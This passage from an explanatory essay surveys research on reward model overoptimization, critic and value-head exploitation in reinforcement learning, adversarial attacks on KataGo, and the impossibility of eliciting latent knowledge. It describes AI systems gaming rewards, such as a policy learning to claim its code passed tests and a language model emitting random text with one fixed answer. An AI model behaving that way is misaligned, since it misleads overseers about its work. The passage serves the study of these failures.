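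Moderate selection still helps. The top-scoring of 10 answers is good 99 percent of the time, because a strange one seldom turns up. The top-scoring of 100 is good 90 percent of the time, and the top-scoring of 1,000 only 37 percent. A single rare error is therefore enough to make quality rise and then fall as the number of answers grows.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), an economic theory paper, treats the problem more generally, modeling the reward model's score as a weighted sum of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters happened to reward. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The smaller λ is, the more the spurious feature can dominate the result. The paper includes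 a case in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the score had looked predictive in the training data.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose answers the test uses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on answers from an existing public dataset and another on answers from the policy they meant to improve. The first ranked 76 percent of the public pairs correctly, but only 59 percent of the policy's pairs. The second ranked 63 percent of the public pairs and 66 percent of the policy's pairs correctly. A benchmark made of public answers would favor the first, yet reward models of that kind were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, where the score rises but true quality doesn't.

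Razin and colleagues' main result is that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can improve a policy more slowly than one that makes many mistakes. This is possible because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the policy learns from the differences between them. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is right, but the push toward the good answer is only a fiftieth as strong as if they scored 1 and 0. Multiplying all the scores by fifty isn't always possible, because scores for answers the policy hardly ever gives may already fill the rest of the reward model's range.

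When the scores of the policy's own answers have a low variance, the time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least in proportion to that variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes the guaranteed minimum time ten times as long. An experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy tested a reward model that squeezed the true reward's scores together without changing their order. This perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than models that ranked only about 60 to 65 percent of the policy's pairs correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training on the true reward.

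Accuracy still matters, particularly over longer training. Razin and colleagues found that with an imperfect reward model, true quality levels off sooner and may then fall. In best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate model is always best. But the same reward model can suit one policy and not another, so no single accuracy figure can show how much a policy will gain from it. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses repeated human ratings to predict how much people would gain from a small amount of optimization against a fixed score.

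### Limiting how far the policy can go

The most common remedy is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that true quality depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a penalty than without one. The two findings are compatible, because a penalty can keep the policy from moving past the point where true quality peaks without making that peak any higher.

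The developers also have to find the peak. In the example with the strange format, a λ of 0.3 produces a policy that gives good answers 92 percent of the time. A λ of 0.1 produces one that gives good answers 2 percent of the time and strange ones nearly all the rest. The average score is higher at 0.1, so the developers need an independent measure of quality to tell that 0.3 is better.

A KL penalty can also be too small when a policy shifts toward rare answers. Suppose a policy starts giving 1 percent of its probability to answers that used to have a one-in-a-million chance, and otherwise behaves as before. This adds only about 0.08 units of KL. If the reward model overrates those answers by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10 while true quality stays about the same.

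Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the original policy. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty for departing from the original policy lets the best-scoring policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they expect that future sources of reward might not be.

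*Correlated Proxies* (2024) recommends replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which it found better at preventing reward hacking both in theory and in experiments. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared change in probability, relative to the original probability. For the policy above, it is about 100. If a policy instead makes an ordinary improvement, raising the probability of the better half of its answers from 50 to 75 percent, KL is 0.13, which is higher than it was for exploiting the one-in-a-million answers. Chi-squared is 0.25, about a four-hundredth of its value for the exploit.

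### Improving the judge

Other remedies change the reward model. One is to train several and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. If four out of five models score the strange answer 2 and the fifth scores it 0, the average is 1.6, still above the 1 that a good answer gets. Using the lowest score instead gives the strange answer 0, which removes the incentive to produce it. Neither method helps if all five models share the error.

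Wolf and colleagues combined the scores of reward models from successive rounds of training, either by averaging them or by taking the lowest. Averaging did no better than using the latest model alone when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million parameters, both methods improved a good deal and came close to the best method in the study.

The pessimism paper fine-tunes a single reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained on this model didn't exploit it, even without a KL penalty. The model will probably also underrate some unfamiliar answers that are good.

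The best method in Wolf and colleagues' study was to collect comparisons of the policy's newest answers and train a new reward model on all the comparisons so far. This works because optimization makes the relevant errors common enough to find. The policy trained with a λ of 0.3 gives the strange answer about 5 percent of the time. If people compare pairs of its answers, nearly 10 percent of the pairs will include exactly one strange answer, up from 0.2 percent. The new reward model can then learn from those pairs that the format deserves no bonus.

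The experiment ran for four rounds, with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In the first round, true quality dropped below its starting level once KL passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed above that level even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained at the end.

Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds of training. If developers cover the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, their formula gives an extra gain of βd log k. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd. That calculation assumes that each round continues from the last, but Wolf and colleagues got their best results by resetting the policy to its starting point each round. When they continued from an overoptimized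 policy, it often failed to recover even with a better reward model, so replacing a bad reward model may not be enough.

### When the rater is wrong

All these remedies try to bring the reward model closer to the ratings, so none of them helps if the ratings are wrong. Gao and colleagues note that people may choose an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. They cite a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own experiments can't show this failure, because the gold model's label is correct by definition.

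Suppose raters compare two pieces of code that they have no time to run. One comes with a claim that it passed every test, and raters prefer it 80 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true. A perfectly fitted reward model will give the claim a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.4 points. The model will be calibrated and predict new ratings as well as possible, and a policy trained on it will learn to claim that its code passed. Fresh labels would confirm the bonus, and every model in an ensemble would assign the same one.

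This fault differs from the strange format, where the reward model was wrong about what people would say and asking them corrected it. Here the reward model predicts their answers correctly, but the policy has learned to influence those answers. In the river example, this is like a forecast that correctly reflects the reading of a rain gauge someone has tampered with.

A proper score doesn't help, because the outcome it compares the report with may be wrong. Suppose a model assigns a 10 percent probability to some code being correct, but a 95 percent probability to the engineer checking it marking it correct. If the squared error is computed from the engineer's verdict, the model minimizes its expected error by reporting 95 percent. The score is still proper, but it rewards an honest forecast of the verdict, not of whether the code is correct.

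### Facts that nobody can check

Eliciting latent knowledge is the general task of training an AI system to report what it believes, even about things its developers can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this task with the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues used to look for incentives. In the paper, an honest answer is one that states what the system considers most likely. An evaluator, such as an engineer or an automatic check, rewards the answer that the evaluator considers most likely.

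Under the paper's assumptions, if a system is capable enough and has enough information to work out the truth, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers therefore rewards honesty wherever the evaluator can recognize the truth. But a second kind of system, called an evaluation simulator, always answers with whatever the evaluator would believe.

Their first theorem on the subject covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Every system that performs optimally across all conditions will then be an evaluation simulator, because an honest answer loses reward whenever the evaluator is predictably wrong. Random mistakes do less harm. If an engineer misjudges one piece of code in ten with no pattern, the honest answer still earns the reward nine times out of ten and remains the best choice.

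The second theorem, the impossibility result, applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. If the engineers label only code simple enough for them to judge perfectly, an honest system and an evaluation simulator earn the same reward on every example, like Dai's two networks. When someone later asks about code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to notice, the honest system reports the flaw and the simulator says the code is correct. A training method that selects systems only by their training performance could produce either one, so it can't guarantee an honest system.

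The theorem shows that the simulator is possible, but not how often training would produce it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that the system's answers affect only its reward. The first assumption makes the problem easier than it is in practice, so relaxing it is unlikely to help.

Developers have two ways around the result. They can make more facts checkable, as Johann Galle did in 1846 when he saw Neptune through a telescope, after astronomers had only inferred that it existed. This reduces the number of questions on which the two systems differ, but probably never to zero. Or they can use a training method that does favor honest systems, for example by examining the network's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as a direction for research and don't claim to have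 a working method.

They also note that their results apply to systems that only answer questions, including Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues record most text as claims that somebody made, to keep what people say separate from what is true, a distinction that an evaluation simulator loses. But on questions nobody can check, the developers would still need evidence besides the system's answers that it had learned to make that distinction.

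## Value estimates that guide an agent's choices

A reward model usually scores a finished answer. But walking across a room or playing a board game takes many actions, and an agent learns faster if it has an estimate of how well it is doing along the way. In the actor-critic design that Demski described, the critic supplies this estimate to the policy, also called the actor.

Suppose a delivery robot has reached the same doorway three times and gone on to earn 4, 6 and 8 points. Each total of later reward is called a return. Training moves the critic's estimate for the doorway toward the average return, 6, because that gives the lowest squared error. The critic is not rewarded for influencing the actor with estimates that are too high or too low. Many systems combine the actor and critic in one network, where the part that outputs the estimate is called the value head.

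The critic will still make mistakes, because its data is limited and the actor's behavior keeps changing. The harm from these mistakes depends mostly on how the actor uses the critic's estimates.

### Subtracting the estimate from the return

In the safest use, the critic only provides a baseline. After the robot takes action a in situation s and earns a return R, training changes the actor's parameters by an amount proportional to

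(R − b(s)) ∇ log π(a|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the actor chooses action a in state s, ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of parameter change that makes action a more likely, and b(s) is the critic's estimate. If the critic expected 6 points from a doorway, earning 9 makes the action the robot took there more likely, and earning 3 makes it less likely.

A wrong baseline doesn't change the average update. To see why, average the baseline's part of the formula over all the actions the actor might choose. Since ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, the average is b(s) times

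Σ π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1 for any parameters. The baseline therefore cancels out, however wrong it is, as long as it doesn't depend on the action chosen.

A wrong baseline adds noise to the actor's updates. Suppose the actor chooses equally often between a good action that returns 1 and a bad one that returns 0, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the good action. The gradient ∇ log π is then +0.5 for the good action and −0.5 for the bad one. With the correct baseline of 0.5, both actions produce an update of +0.25. With a baseline of 10, the good action produces −4.5 and the bad one +5. These updates still average +0.25, but the actor would need about 360 attempts before the noise in the average shrank to the size of the signal.

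Noise can also do lasting damage if the updates are large. With a baseline of −10, every attempt strongly reinforces whichever action the actor tried. A few unlucky choices could make the bad action so likely that the actor hardly ever tries the good one again. But the critic's error doesn't systematically push the actor toward the bad action.

Developers use the same technique to train language models. In PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, a value head estimates, partway through an answer, the reward the finished answer will get. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in 2025, without a value head. It had the model write several answers to each question and used their average reward as the baseline.

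Another 2025 method, ByteDance's VAPO, showed that a value head can still be worthwhile if developers prepare it well. VAPO first trains the value head to predict the rewards that a fixed policy earned. A model with 32 billion parameters then scored 60 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 11 percent when the researchers skipped this step. Noise alone may not explain so large a drop, because a bad value head can also bias VAPO's updates. The cancellation above requires the full observed return, but VAPO replaces some later rewards with the value head's estimates.

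### Climbing the estimate

Some methods leave the return out of the actor's update. In DDPG, which DeepMind researchers published in 2015 for tasks such as controlling a robot's joints, the critic estimates the return for each combination of situation and action. Training then adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises that estimate. This is efficient because the actor doesn't have to find out by trial and error which way to change its action. But the critic's mistakes no longer cancel, because the actor moves toward any action the critic overrates.

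Suppose a robot can drive at any speed v from 0 to 10, and its true return is v(6 − v), which peaks at 9 when the speed is 3. So far it has tried only speeds 0, 1 and 2, which returned 0, 5 and 8. A critic that fits a straight line to these results is off by at most 0.7 on each. But the line keeps rising, so the actor raises the speed to 10, where the critic predicts a return of about 40 and the true return is −40.

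Here the critic's mistake will show as soon as the robot drives at full speed, and the critic will learn from the result. An actor that exploits its critic therefore produces the data that corrects the critic, much as new comparisons correct a reward model. But the correction comes only after the bad action, and the actor may then switch to another action the critic overrates.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger showed in 2018 that DDPG's critic did predict higher returns than its actor went on to earn. Their method, TD3, trains two critics. The actor climbs the estimate of one, but the targets from which both critics learn use the lower of the two estimates. (These targets are partly the critics' own estimates of later reward, which the next section takes up.)

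The example of ten equally good options from the first section shows why this helps. If the actor picks the action that one critic rates highest, that critic's estimate is too high by 1.54 on average. A second critic with independent errors does not tend to overrate the same action, so the lower of the two estimates is too low by about 0.05 on average. Real critics that learn from the same data share many of their errors, so the protection is weaker.

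The lower-of-two rule is one of several changes in TD3, so Fujimoto and colleagues removed each in turn to measure its effect. On a simulated four-legged robot, removing the rule cut the score from about 4,200 to about 850. On a simulated running cheetah, removing it made almost no difference. The harm from overestimation evidently varies widely between tasks.

### Guiding a search

A program can also use a value estimate to look ahead. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, has a policy head that suggests moves and a value head that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Its search plays out promising moves, uses the value head to evaluate the resulting positions, and favors moves that lead to high estimates. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

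KataGo's value head learns to predict the winner from games that the program plays against itself. Its training doesn't reward misreporting, and nobody can tamper with the result of a finished game. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo almost every time (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

Their adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to the network's internals. When the adversary looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's to predict the replies. A new adversary would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so Wang and colleagues started it against early versions of KataGo and gradually moved it up to the strongest.

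The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule, then trained another adversary with about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it doesn't beat KataGo by being good at Go.

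In a typical game that KataGo lost to the adversary, its value head put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A forecast of 99 percent may well be right 99 percent of the time over ordinary games, but the adversary steers toward the games in which it is wrong.

More search gave only limited protection. With ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home computers, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. A deeper search is more likely to find the capture, but until it does, it relies on a value head that rates the ring as safe.

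A Go expert among the researchers learned the trick from records of the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. By contrast, when the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, he took a two-stone head start himself, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

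In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, attributes the weakness to rules of thumb the network seems to have learned about which groups of stones are safe. These rules work for ordinary groups but fail for groups that form a loop, and loops are too rare in self-play for the network to learn the exceptions.

A value head can misjudge rare patterns even when nobody is attacking it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a puzzle with two unusual capturing sequences in which another Go network predicted the opposite of the true outcome for some positions. The study suggests that the network had seen too few such patterns in training.

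### Defenses that didn't hold

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. In one of the other two, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighborhoods.

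| Defense | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training, 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% |
| More such positions, 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring. The variations look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn to stop them almost one by one. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This attack beat a late 2023 network in 91 percent of games at 512 visits, though it worked less well against deeper search.

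The defenses did make attacks harder. One attacker was trained from an early starting point with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing. It won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it fairly easy to defend against any fixed attack. The defenses failed because the attacker could keep learning after the defender had stopped.

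Wu says in the undated interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. Ring size, surrounding groups and remaining escape routes combine in too many ways to cover by adding examples. According to the KataGo project's updates, its self-play began switching to stronger transformer networks in August 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of the ring attack on these networks. The vision transformer result is a reason not to assume that the switch fixes the problem, although that program was weaker than KataGo and had far less training.

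A card game provides some evidence that this isn't limited to Go. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The study ran this test only once for each program, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a program's record against ordinary opponents seems to be a poor guide to how it will do against one trained to beat it.

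### Must a critic withstand its own actor?

KataGo's attackers were separate programs trained to make it lose. An agent's own planning might exploit its value function in the same way, without any opponent. AI alignment researchers have debated online whether a value function must therefore be secure against every plan its agent could think of.

Some argue that an agent's value function must be secure against manipulation when the agent searches possible futures for the one that function rates highest. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to earn money by doing tasks, but the value function rates counterfeit money just as highly. A good enough search will find the counterfeiting plan, and improving the agent's model of the world will make it better at finding bad plans as well as good ones.

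Their opponents reply that this is a bad way to plan, and that capable agents won't work like that. An actor trained by a critic responds to features of its situation that led to reward in the past, rather than searching for the plan the critic would score highest. If the actor never made counterfeit money in training, the critic never reinforced any interest in doing so, and the high score the critic would have given it doesn't affect the actor. The agent may be able to think of counterfeiting without being inclined to do it.

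They compare this with choosing pictures by a face detector's score. If a program adjusts every pixel to maximize the score, it will probably produce meaningless patterns that fool the detector. If it generates 10,000 realistic pictures and keeps the five with the highest scores, they will probably all show faces. The detector is the same in both cases, but in the second the program chooses only among realistic pictures.

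The other side accepts that limited selection is safer, but doubts that useful planning can stay so limited. An agent makes many choices in succession, and their effects add up. The actor also learns a good deal about the critic's mistakes from the critic's training signals. If the critic slightly overrates blue diamonds, the actor will learn to value blueness, and a resourceful actor that later finds a bucket of blue paint might start painting diamonds. There is no particular reason to expect the actor's own mistakes to keep it away from every plan the critic overrates.

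The evidence so far supports part of each argument. In every game, KataGo searches for moves that its own value head rates highly, and it is still superhuman against ordinary opponents, apparently because normal play rarely leads to large rings of stones. So a flawed value function can work well as long as the agent stays near familiar situations. But DDPG's actor drifts toward actions its critic overrates, even though it has no opponent and doesn't plan ahead. The actor needs no goal of its own for this to happen, because training adjusts it toward whatever actions the critic rates highly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far training or planning will take an agent from the situations its critic was trained on.

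### Checking an update before learning from it

Another approach uses the critic to decide what the agent should learn. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds on an old proposal that an agent should judge any change to itself by its current values. The paper's method, MCVL, is meant to stop an agent from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

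The agent first trains on experience that contains no exploits, and learns a critic and a model of the reward. Later, whenever the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from what the reward model predicted, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains them for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. MCVL then simulates how each copy would behave and scores both using the original agent's reward model and critic. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience.

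In one test, an agent is supposed to push a box upward, but a faulty button gives it five points per press, and pressing the button repeatedly moves the box down. An ordinary agent learns to keep pressing. With MCVL, the copy of the agent that learns from a button press starts neglecting the box, and that behavior scores worse under the original agent's estimates. In another version of the task, collecting the five points doesn't interfere with the box, and MCVL lets the agent learn to collect them.

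Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards. The agents with MCVL did about as well on the real task as agents trained on the true reward. The extra checking made training on the robots take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

The copies had to be trained for many steps. When MCVL compared the agent before and after a single training step, it didn't reliably prevent exploits, because one step hardly changes what the agent does. By the time the agent's behavior does change, the critic has already learned to assign the exploit a high value.

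The protection depends on how accurately MCVL scores each copy. Suppose each score is always within ε of the copy's true performance. In the worst case, the worse copy's score is ε too high and the better copy's is ε too low, so MCVL will always reject an experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, but it might accept one that does less harm. This guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses could accumulate.

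Opryshko and colleagues also show how ε depends on the two learned parts. With the usual settings in their grid worlds, where the simulation runs for 30 steps and each later reward counts 5 percent less than the one before, ε is at most

15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q,

where ε_R is the reward model's largest error in any situation and ε_Q is the critic's. Rewards range from −1 to 1. If the reward model is never off by more than 0.05 and the critic is perfect, the guarantee rules out losses greater than about 1.6. If the reward model is off by 1 in even a single situation, the guarantee allows losses of up to 31, when the largest possible loss is 40. This is a worst case. The same errors often affect both copies' scores and cancel in the comparison, so MCVL usually does better than the guarantee suggests.

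Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which they froze the reward model after the first stage and let the agent learn from its predictions without any checks. This agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of MCVL's benefit in most tasks could have come from having a good reward model. In one of the other two, the agent could take a shortcut that it should avoid even when no supervisor was present. The frozen model was inaccurate there and performance collapsed, while MCVL continued to work.

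One of the ten runs with a frozen reward model on a simulated four-legged robot failed in the way the blue paint argument predicts. The policy exploited errors in the model, so its predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve while its true performance collapsed.

Adding more supervisors to the supervisor task changed only what the agent saw, but it made MCVL less consistent at catching exploits because the reward model predicted poorly in the unfamiliar scene. Most of the tests simulated the two copies with the environment's true rules, which a real robot wouldn't have, although a learned simulation worked in the box task.

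MCVL also can't correct values that are wrong from the start. With no exploit-free training, it did no better than an ordinary agent in the box task. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. If the reward model already rewards collecting those items, the copy that circles will score higher, and MCVL will let the agent learn to circle.

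## Estimates trained on their own later estimates

The robot's critic learned from complete returns, but many critics learn from a quicker target. When the robot moves from situation s to situation s′ and earns a reward r on the way, training moves the estimate V(s) toward

r + γV(s′).

V(s′) is the critic's own estimate of all the reward that follows, and the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The immediate reward plus γV(s′) is the temporal-difference target, and researchers call learning from one's own estimates bootstrapping. The river office did much the same when it graded Thursday's forecast against Friday's.

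There are good reasons to train an estimate on later estimates. Suppose a new doorway leads into a corridor that the robot has crossed a thousand times. The reward from any one trip depends on luck further along. The corridor's estimate averages that luck over all the earlier trips, so it is usually a better guide to the doorway's value than the reward from one trip. The critic can also learn after every step instead of waiting for the trip to end, and it can use steps recorded while the robot followed another policy.

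Only the reward r comes from the world, but that is enough to correct the estimates if training updates every situation. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) restates the standard result that replacing every estimate with its exact target multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to 9 or less, then to 8.1 or less, and is below 0.1 after 44 rounds. The effect of bad initial guesses fades, and the rewards determine the values. But in practice the data rarely cover every situation.

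### A perfect fit to the wrong value

Suppose state s always leads to state s′ with no reward, both states are truly worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The data include the step from s to s′ but nothing about what happens after s′. If the critic has V(s′) = 100, the target for s is 90, so V(s) = 90 has zero training error even though it is wrong by 90.

The Bellman error is the gap between an estimate and its average target. Fujimoto and colleagues use a two-situation example like this one and prove that whenever the policy can get from a situation in the data to one that is missing, infinitely many wrong sets of values have zero Bellman error on the data.

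A low Bellman error can hide large errors in the value estimates, even with complete data. The Bellman error equals the error in V(s) minus γ times the average error in V(s′), so errors in the same direction largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a critic that overrates every situation by 100 has a Bellman error of 1. That is about the average size of the Bellman error for a critic whose estimates are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, even though the first critic's estimates are off by a hundred times as much.

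Fujimoto and colleagues compared two training methods on five simulated robots. One method adjusts both V(s) and V(s′) to bring the two sides together. The other holds a copy of V(s′) fixed for a while and adjusts only V(s). The data came from an expert policy, with varying amounts of noise added to its actions.

On the simulated humanoid, the method that adjusts both sides had a squared Bellman error of 1.11 on the expert's own data, and its values were off by 6 percent of the average true value. At the highest noise level, where about half the actions were random, its Bellman error fell to 0.07 but its values were off by 63 percent. On the same noisy data, the method with the fixed copy had a Bellman error of 484, yet its values were off by only 10 percent.

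The first method can lower its loss by changing the target to match the estimate. The second treats the target as fixed, just as Demski's predictor treats outcomes as fixed.

Holding the target fixed doesn't make it correct, however. The second method still depends on the network's estimates being accurate in situations missing from its training data, and its loss is no better a measure of accuracy. Bellman error is a usable training objective when the data come from the policy whose value the critic is learning. But developers need to compare each critic's estimates with the returns the policy actually received to find out which critic is more accurate. In the small example, a single recorded visit to s′ that ended with no reward would pull V(s′), and then V(s), toward 0.

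### Choosing inside the target

Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each situation. Its target assumes that the agent will take whichever next action looks best:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

The consumer's choice is now part of the training target. In the earlier example of ten equally good options, picking the highest estimate led to an average disappointment of 1.54. In Q-learning, an estimate inflated in this way becomes part of the target for the previous step.

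Suppose every situation offers ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the estimates pick up fresh, independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 at every step. In the first round, the highest estimate averages 1.54, so the target averages 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.39. In the next round, the estimates center on 1.39, the highest averages 2.92, and the target rises to 2.63. The bias b stops growing when

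b = 0.9(b + 1.54),

which gives about 13.9. With γ = 0.99 it would be about 152. Once the bias has settled, the estimates agree with their targets on average, so the training error gives no hint that anything is wrong.

The highest of several estimates can be too high even when their errors aren't independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider m equally good actions whose value estimates have errors that average zero and have a mean square of C. They prove that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 1/3.

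The bias does harm because it differs between situations. Bootstrapping passes the errors back to the estimates for earlier situations, so the agent learns to head for situations it overrates. If the bias were the same everywhere, the best action would still look best. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver studied DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning with a neural network. Its estimates were consistently higher than the returns it went on to earn. In two games where the overestimation was extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimation began.

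Double Q-learning addresses this bias. Like TD3, it keeps two sets of estimates, but it uses one to choose the action and the other to supply that action's value. If their errors are independent, the second set's estimate for the chosen action averages 0 in the example, so the bias doesn't arise. For Atari, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used an older copy of the same network as the second set, which made the estimates much more accurate and raised the scores in several games. But an older copy shares many of the current network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial.

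### Estimates that grow without limit

A bias of 13.9 is at least finite. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that bootstrapped estimates can also grow forever. In their example, a critic has a single adjustable number w and values one situation at w and the next at 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. If training updates only the first situation, its target is γ × 2w, and each update changes w in proportion to

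2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w.

When γ is above 0.5, this has the same sign as w, so every update moves w further from zero. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8 percent per update, so a starting value of 1 passes 2,000 within 100 updates. Raising the first estimate toward its target raises the target 1.8 times as much, so the gap between them grows.

Updating the second situation would lower w. In the original example, that situation mostly leads back to itself, so its target is about γ × 2w, which is below its estimate of 2w. With γ = 0.9, an update there lowers w by about half as much as an update to the first situation raises it. An agent that learns from its own experience stays in the second situation for many steps per visit, so w shrinks to 0. The estimate grows without bound only when the situations appear in the data in different proportions than in the policy's own experience.

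According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), such failures arise because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimize any fixed objective. This matters for the claim that training for accuracy protects estimates from manipulation, because a critic trained toward a moving target may not become more accurate by any fixed measure.

Neural networks seem to behave better than the example suggests. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues ran 336 versions of DQN on 57 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018). They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning, estimates went above 100 in 61 percent of runs and often passed a million, but they never grew without limit and typically fell back below 100. Taking the target from a separate, slowly updated copy of the network made estimates above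 100 much rarer. Surprisingly, larger networks produced them more often.

Using more real rewards in each target also helped. Instead of relying on its own estimate after one step, the critic can add up the rewards from n steps and only then use its estimate. The drawback is that those rewards came from whatever policy collected the data, which may have acted worse than the policy the critic is evaluating. For a task of H steps, *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) approximates the critic's squared error as

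(H/n)L + (1 − 1/n)²H²A²,

where L is the squared error in fitting each target and A is how much worse the recorded actions were, on average, than the evaluated policy's. With H = 100, L = 1 and A = 0.1, the typical error is 10 for n = 1, falls to 8.7 for n = 2, and is back at almost 10 for n = 100. Real rewards tie the estimate to the world, but they have to be rewards for the behavior in question.

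### Language models that vote on their own answers

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics without an answer key. The model answered each problem 32 times and received a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. Its training target therefore came entirely from its own output, whereas a critic's target includes a real reward.

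On two of three sets of training problems, training the model for agreement improved its performance on new problems about as much as training it with the answer key did. On the third, harder set, the model improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while its reward for agreement jumped. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earns the highest possible reward for agreement.

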